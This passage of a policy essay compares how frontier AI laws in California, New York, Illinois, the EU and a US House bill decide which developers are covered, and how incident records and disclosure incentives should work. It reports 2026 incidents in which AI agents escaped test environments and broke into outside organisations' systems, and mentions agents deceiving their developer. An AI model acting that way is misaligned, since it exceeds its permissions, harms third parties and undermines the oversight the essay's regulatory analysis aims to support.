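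A short record doesn't justify punishing a firm, but regulators should be more cautious about granting it privileges and should inspect it more, because inspections provide the information that the record lacks. In American trucking, for example, a new carrier operates on probation for 18 months and has to pass a safety audit, usually within the first 12. A similar rule for AI should cover only newcomers whose models are dangerous enough to need an audit, since compliance costs are hardest on start-ups.

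### The incidents of 2026

Frontier developers' records of incidents grew much longer in the second half of 2026. Most of the incidents involved an agent that escaped a test environment or exceeded its permissions and reached outside systems. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* describes the incidents made public by late September.

| Developer | What became public | Who disclosed it |
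|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The intrusion at Hugging Face, breaches of Australian government sites, and others; more than 15 incidents in two months by Reuters' count | Hugging Face, OpenAI, outside researchers and Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic | Agents that left a supposedly isolated test environment and entered outside organisations' systems | Anthropic, after searching its own records |
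| Google and Meta | Similar escapes from test environments | The companies, after similar searches |

Hugging Face announced the July break-in before anyone knew who was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). That delay looks like a monitoring failure rather than an attempt to hide anything. Anthropic then checked its own systems and found that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported in July. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case.

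The incidents differed a great deal in seriousness, but a regulator that only counted them would treat them as equal. Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the most severe event his company had seen. In another case, OpenAI's agents read public information on the websites of two American agencies, and the company found no evidence of compromised accounts.

OpenAI's larger total also doesn't show that it is more careless than Anthropic. Rose could compare airlines because she knew how many flights each had made. For AI, a regulator would need to know how many hours each developer's agents had run, with what permissions, and how thoroughly the developer had searched for problems. An equally careful company that ran twice as many agents would have twice as many incidents. The Hindustan Times account lists no incident at xAI, but an outsider can't tell from this alone whether xAI had none or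 hadn't found any.

The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters for *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026). Axios reported the same month that the investigation had started before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the FTC finds that a developer deceived the public about safety, the likely result is a consent order, with fines only if the developer later breaks it. The FTC can therefore begin a record in Harrington's sense, but its main powers concern unfair and deceptive conduct, and it has no system for grading containment failures as the NRC grades reactor faults.

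### When a record punishes honesty

Most of Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's incidents became public because the companies looked for them. If every disclosed incident led to stricter treatment, companies would have a reason not to look.

The earlier example shows how strong this reason can be. A developer's staff discover that an agent broke into another company's computers, and there is a 1 in 5 chance that anyone outside will find out if they keep quiet. Any known incident brings a fine and ten years of oversight, which together cost the developer $270 million. Reporting therefore costs $270 million for certain, while keeping quiet has an expected cost of $54 million. If the regulator relied only on punishing concealment, it would need an extra penalty of more than $1,080 million to make reporting cheaper. It could instead waive the fine and require only two years of oversight for a developer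 that reports promptly and fixes the fault. Reporting would then cost $50 million, slightly less than the expected cost of keeping quiet.

In March 2018, Google found a flaw that had exposed data from up to 500,000 accounts on its social network, Google+. It told nobody outside the company for about seven months, until the *Wall Street Journal* was about to report the flaw. Staff had warned in an internal memo that disclosure would probably attract regulators' attention and comparisons with Cambridge Analytica. Google said it had found no evidence that anyone had misused the data.

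Aviation has a better arrangement, in which pilots have been able since 1976 to report their own mistakes to a system NASA runs. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, though it may still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. By giving up some punishment, the FAA learns about near misses it would otherwise never hear of.

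An AI regulator could copy both the leniency and its limits. A developer that reports an incident promptly should still have to compensate the victims, and a fifth report of the same fault should count against the developer, because it has plainly failed to fix the problem. The regulator should treat an incident most severely when the developer knew about it but an outsider had to reveal it. Present law mostly gives developers the opposite incentives, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates.

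### What a stock market listing adds

SpaceX and Anthropic now face another kind of scrutiny. A listed company's chief executive and finance chief must personally certify its regular reports, and investors can sue if the reports mislead them. Alphabet, Google's parent, was sued this way after telling shareholders there was nothing significant to add to its list of risks while it was hiding the flaw in Google+. A federal appeals court let the lawsuit go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet settled in 2024 for $350 million, far more than the FTC's 2012 fine.

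The duty covers only *material* information, which is information a reasonable investor would probably consider important. If one of Anthropic's agents did $20 million of damage to a hospital and Anthropic paid for all of it, the payment would be about 0.06% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. A payment that small wouldn't usually be material by itself, though Anthropic might decide that investors would want to know about the accident because it can damage the company's reputation.

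The rule on cyberattacks has a similar gap. Since December 2023, listed companies have generally had four business days to report a cybersecurity incident once they decide it is material. But the rule covers only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data. Anthropic would very likely have to report the theft of its model weights. The rule wouldn't seem to apply if Anthropic's agents broke into someone else's network and left its own unharmed, although outsiders have more reason to fear such a break-in than the theft.

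A stock market listing doesn't oblige a developer to disclose how much it spends on safety. Anthropic's prospectus calls safety work "resource-intensive" but gives no figure, according to Hindustan Times. The company said separately that about 6% of its AI research computing power went to safety in a sample week in July. Investors may not need regular figures to value the shares, but a regulator comparing developers would want them from every developer, measured the same way. It would also need the power to demand them from OpenAI, which has no public shareholders to report to.

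## How AI laws decide which developers are covered

The four main laws on frontier AI, from California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, all begin with the training compute of a developer's models. The three states then reserve most of their duties for developers with high revenue, which even a charity or a company that loses $10 billion a year can have. None of the four laws makes a developer's safety duties depend on whether it seeks profit, has shareholders, trades on a stock exchange or has broken the rules before.

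### One template in three states

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, set the pattern. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives its three main definitions:

- A *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. (A foundation model learns from broad data and can do many kinds of task, so a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins doesn't count.)
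- A *frontier developer* is anyone who has used that much compute to train a model, or has started to.
- A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A developer can estimate before training starts whether a model will need more operations than that. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text the model learns from. A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 35 trillion fragments of text, therefore needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹³) = 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold.

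New York and Illinois adopted nearly identical definitions, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and avoid misleading people about catastrophic risks. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and normally report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally.

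Illinois's governor signed a similar law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out that neither of the other states requires this.

Under the New York and Illinois laws, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. OpenAI would have had to report it if the damage had been enormous, or if the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

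New York's main penalty clause also applies only to large frontier developers. A small frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law, but the attorney general can't use that clause to fine it.

New York once planned to judge developers by their spending. An earlier text from the New York State Senate defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, and it did not mention revenue. An older definition, which the legal database Counsel Stack still carries, also covered *distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. It counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. When New York dropped the spending test and the distillation provision, it gave up its best means of fully covering a rich start-up with no sales or a cheap imitation of a powerful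 model.

### Universities and outside testers

The RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York State for their academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-supported research computing consortium. A university in Manhattan could therefore train a frontier model as academic research without owing any of the Act's duties, but a Massachusetts university that ran the same model in New York would not be exempt.

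Without an exemption, the revenue test can have strange results for universities. The New York and Illinois definitions cover any nongovernmental organisation, which includes a private university but perhaps not a state one, and they count revenue from all sources. A private university with a hospital can easily take in more than $500 million a year, so it could be a large frontier developer even if it has never sold any AI.

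Companies get a much narrower research exemption. In both states, giving an outsider access to a model doesn't count as deploying it if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer can therefore let outside experts test a model before it has to publish the report that accompanies a release. The exemption is sensible because it makes testing easier without freeing the developer from its other duties.

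### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Among these models, the heaviest duties apply to those with *systemic risk*. Their providers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

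The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than expected for its compute, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable or has a comparable impact. The Commission may consider test results, the model's size and how many people use it. The number of users measures the model's reach rather than the company's wealth.

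The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that a broad definition of frontier models burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one misses risky models. Unlike the state laws, the European approach lets officials correct both mistakes. But it can also leave a provider less sure in advance whether it will be covered, and the provider could dispute a designation in court, as MetLife did.

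Two clauses exclude some research, and neither requires the researcher to be a nonprofit. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A listed company can therefore rely on Article 2(8) while it prepares a product, and a university loses the Article 2(6) exclusion if it also sells the model to businesses.

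Article 2(8) is a serious gap if models can cause harm before release, as OpenAI's internal model did at Hugging Face. Lawyers could dispute whether an accidental attack on a real company counts as "testing in real world conditions". The Commission may at least know that such a model exists, because a provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold.

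### The bill in Congress

The U.S. Congress hadn't passed a law on frontier AI by November 2026. The most detailed bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Obernolte sponsors in the House. Its July text keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but adds tests of both revenue and spending over the previous 36 months.

| Category | Revenue over 36 months | Spending on AI development over 36 months | Main duties |
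|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; hire an auditor each year to check compliance with it |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, and have a licensed organisation judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

A developer counts as a large frontier developer only if it meets both financial tests, so a start-up that had spent $6 billion but sold nothing wouldn't qualify. This is hard to justify, because a firm that has spent $1 billion can afford an auditor even if it has no sales.

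The bill would also let a new official in the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold because they let developers build equally capable models with less compute. Raising the threshold makes sense when models at the old level have proved harmless, but the official should be able to lower it too.

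The bill is stricter about incidents than the state laws are. It would count any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, even if nobody was hurt, so the break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes covering any developer that has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A developer wouldn't need any revenue to be covered, and its own use of a model would count as deployment. The group also says the Trump administration now regularly prevents releases on criteria it hasn't specified. If so, the administration could block a release even by a developer that meets none of the published tests.

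### Where ownership and past violations appear

Ownership affects what a developer has to file in New York. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer has to list only owners of 50% or more, probably because federal securities law already requires large shareholders of listed companies to identify themselves. OpenAI would have to name several investors, while Anthropic might have nobody to name. Anthropic's founders have most of the votes but far less than half of the equity, and a court might have to decide which counts as an "interest". These disclosure rules don't change either company's safety duties.

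A developer's record affects the size of its fines. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Illinois set the same limits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic takes in $3 million in a little over half an hour, at the rate it earned money in the first nine months of 2026, so the increase by itself would deter it very little. A developer's record doesn't change how often it is inspected under these laws. Illinois requires an audit every year, whatever the last auditor found.

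### The case for judging the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think legislators should look at the company instead of its models when deciding who is covered, much as financial regulators do with banks. Dean Ball also wrote the certification proposal behind SB 813.

They accept that laws often have to rely on proxies, but expect training compute to become a worse and worse proxy for danger. No research has shown that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. This threshold became prominent in California through SB 1047, an earlier bill whose supporters mostly saw it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

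In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed that bill, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Much of its advantage came from *inference compute*, the operations a model performs while someone is using it, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't count. Suppose two copies of one model try to break into a network, one for a minute and the other for a week. The second is more likely to succeed, though both have the same training compute. OpenAI also released a smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding although it was almost certainly below the threshold. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

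Even training compute is hard to count. A developer may abandon a run halfway and restart it, let a model keep learning after release, or use an old model to write practice problems for a new one. The state laws count later fine-tuning, but their definitions don't mention compute used to write practice problems. If a developer spends 4 × 10²⁵ operations writing them and 8 × 10²⁵ on training, the total is above the threshold, but only the 8 × 10²⁵ clearly counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to exploit such gaps and states to fill them in different ways.

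The problem gets worse if AI systems take over AI research, which Anthropic has told its investors is its plan. A covered model might design a more capable successor that needs only a tenth of the compute and so could fall below the threshold.

A law could avoid proxies by covering any model with a dangerous ability. But a developer could then avoid being covered by not looking for such abilities, and the public mostly depends on developers to look for them. Experts also disagree about which signs of danger matter, and some of those signs may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

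Ball and Ramakrishnan's other main argument is that some risks come from what a developer does rather than from the properties of any one model. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee meant to stop a dangerous launch. Models that are fairly safe alone can also be dangerous together. For example, one might be a skilled agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, while another has that knowledge but is too weak to act on it. If the developer lets the two exchange information, testing each one separately could miss the danger.

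They compare this with the difference between a bank and a drug maker. What a drug maker does after a drug leaves the factory normally doesn't make that drug more dangerous, so a regulator can approve it as a product. But a bank that manages itself badly can make a safe account risky overnight. They think a frontier developer is more like the bank.

They also reject laws that regulate each *use* of AI, because a customer has no good way to find out whether a model has learned to deceive people, and because such laws can reach very many harmless activities. Under a Texas bill from 2025, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm would decide who saw the ad.

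### A test of $1 billion a year

One sample test covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. Legislators could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a model-based test.

They expect this kind of test to need fewer changes than a compute threshold, because companies' budgets change more slowly than the methods for building models. It would exempt small companies and let a regulator with few experts concentrate on perhaps five to ten American firms. It would also avoid arguments about when a modified model becomes a new one, because a covered company would report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in any of its models, and report major decisions in between.

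A developer that spends $1.8 billion a year could avoid the test by dividing the work between two subsidiaries that spend $900 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. They also think a regulator would easily notice a sham split because there are so few firms at the frontier. Their reply is convincing, and the state laws take a similar precaution by adding affiliates' revenue together.

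They have more trouble with a small developer that builds something dangerous on less than $1 billion. They concede that entity-based rules may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. The largest developers would still need special rules, they argue, because new dangers would probably appear in their models first. To limit the risk from other developers, they suggest making hospitals, power grids and other critical systems harder to attack, perhaps with the help of the best models. They admit that they don't have a very good answer to the rest of the problem.

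Falling costs could make this happen quickly. If the cost of building a model with a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that cost $1 billion today would cost about $37 million in three years. A $1 billion threshold would cover the first company to build it but miss many of those that followed. The sample wording also covers only research that foreseeably aims at reasoning comparable to a typical person's, so a company could claim that it had more modest aims.

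### The case for compute and capability tests

Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that training compute is a flawed measure, but a regulator also needs a test it can apply early and check. Toner and Fist made the case for using compute after a series of workshops, when Helen Toner was still a director of OpenAI's nonprofit. For a given type of model, more training compute strongly predicts more ability. Compute is also fairly easy to define and verify, and developers without much money can't reach a high compute threshold.

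California's legislature apparently values the same qualities. It told the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how early developers can tell whether they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A spending test lets developers tell fairly early, since companies plan their budgets. But outsiders would struggle to verify the answer, because a company has a lot of freedom over what it calls research. Computing use is easier to verify, since a data centre's owner can often confirm how many chips a developer used and for how long.

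Toner and Fist didn't think compute alone would be enough. They said developers might hide some of their compute, much as bank customers split large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. They discussed adding criteria based on a model's abilities, cost or number of users. Americans for Responsible Innovation would start with compute and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* likewise treats compute as workable for now.

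If a law covered only developers whose models were found to have dangerous abilities, developers might avoid it by not testing for them. That is a good reason not to make capability the only criterion. A law can also cover developers based on their compute or spending, require them to look for dangerous abilities, and impose stricter duties if they find any, so that they gain nothing by refusing to test.

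Supporters of revenue tests include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which argues in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* that tests of cost or compute often catch the small companies they are meant to spare. This is true, because building a frontier model is expensive even for a company with no customers. But whether that is a mistake depends on the rule's purpose. It makes sense to spare a small company an expensive form about consumer complaints, but much less sense to spare it from reporting that its agent has escaped. Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in which test is used, because it is an investor in Safe Superintelligence, which had no product when the firm invested.

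### Five developers

The differences are easier to see with five imaginary developers. Suppose their finances have not changed in three years, and that a safety law ought to cover in full only the four with dangerous models.

| Developer | Training compute of its largest model | Revenue a year | AI development spending a year | Is the model dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed conglomerate with a shopping assistant | 4 × 10²⁵ | $200 billion | $1.5 billion | No |
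| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | 8 × 10²⁶ | $30 billion | $25 billion | Yes |
| Start-up that hasn't released anything | 3 × 10²⁶ | None | $2 billion | Yes |
| Private New York universities doing academic research together | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $10 billion, from tuition, grants and hospitals | $90 million | Yes |
| Foreign developer that lets anyone download its models | 6 × 10²⁵ | $300 million | $600 million | Yes |

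All five operate in Europe and in the three states. The results for the universities under the state laws assume that the whole group counts as one developer.

| Developer | State laws | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conglomerate | Not covered | Presumed covered, but can contest it | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
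| PBC | Full duties | Covered | Covered, in the top tier | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up | Basic duties only | Outside the Act until release | Not a large developer | Covered | Covered |
| Universities | Exempt in New York; large under the definitions in California and Illinois | Exempt if the model is solely for research | Not a large developer | Not covered | Not covered |
| Foreign developer | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

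The PBC meets every test, and would still do so if it became an ordinary corporation with the same finances. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business would almost certainly meet them all too, so for these companies the duties themselves matter far more than the tests for who is covered.

The FRONTIER Act's main duties apply to only one of the four dangerous developers. The start-up is exempt from them because it has no revenue, and the universities are exempt because they have spent $270 million over three years, less than the $1 billion threshold. The state laws do somewhat better, but the basic duties they place on the start-up don't include a safety framework or an audit. If the start-up began selling in January 2027 and took in $2 billion that year, it still wouldn't be a large frontier developer until 2028, because the state laws use the previous calendar year's revenue.

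Ball and Ramakrishnan's test covers the start-up even before it has any sales. If a better algorithm let the start-up train an equally dangerous model with only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, their test would still cover it, but the state laws and both federal proposals would not. This is the best result for their approach. However, the test also covers the conglomerate, which spends a lot on a harmless shopping assistant, and misses the universities, which spend little on a dangerous model. Both results are consistent with their aim of covering the largest developers.

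The state laws and both federal proposals don't cover the foreign developer because its largest model used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's test doesn't cover it because it spends less than $1 billion a year. EU law does cover it, because the EU's compute threshold is lower and releasing a model openly doesn't exempt a provider from the duties for systemic risk. American legislators could lower their own threshold to 10²⁵, but that wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded, and a state attorney general might have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no American assets. Coverage would help most if the developer had to test the model before releasing it and cared enough about the American market to comply.

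Many of these results depend on the invented numbers, so the table can't show which test would make the fewest mistakes in practice. But the tests fail in different cases, which suggests combining them. A law that covered anyone who used more than 10²⁵ operations or spent more than $1 billion a year, with no exemption for universities, would catch all five developers. The conglomerate could then be excused after showing that its model was harmless. Toner and Fist discussed such a broad law, with ways for companies to exempt themselves. It would cover many developers that turned out to pose little danger, so it would be reasonable only if the first duties were light, such as registering a model and reporting the results of standard tests.
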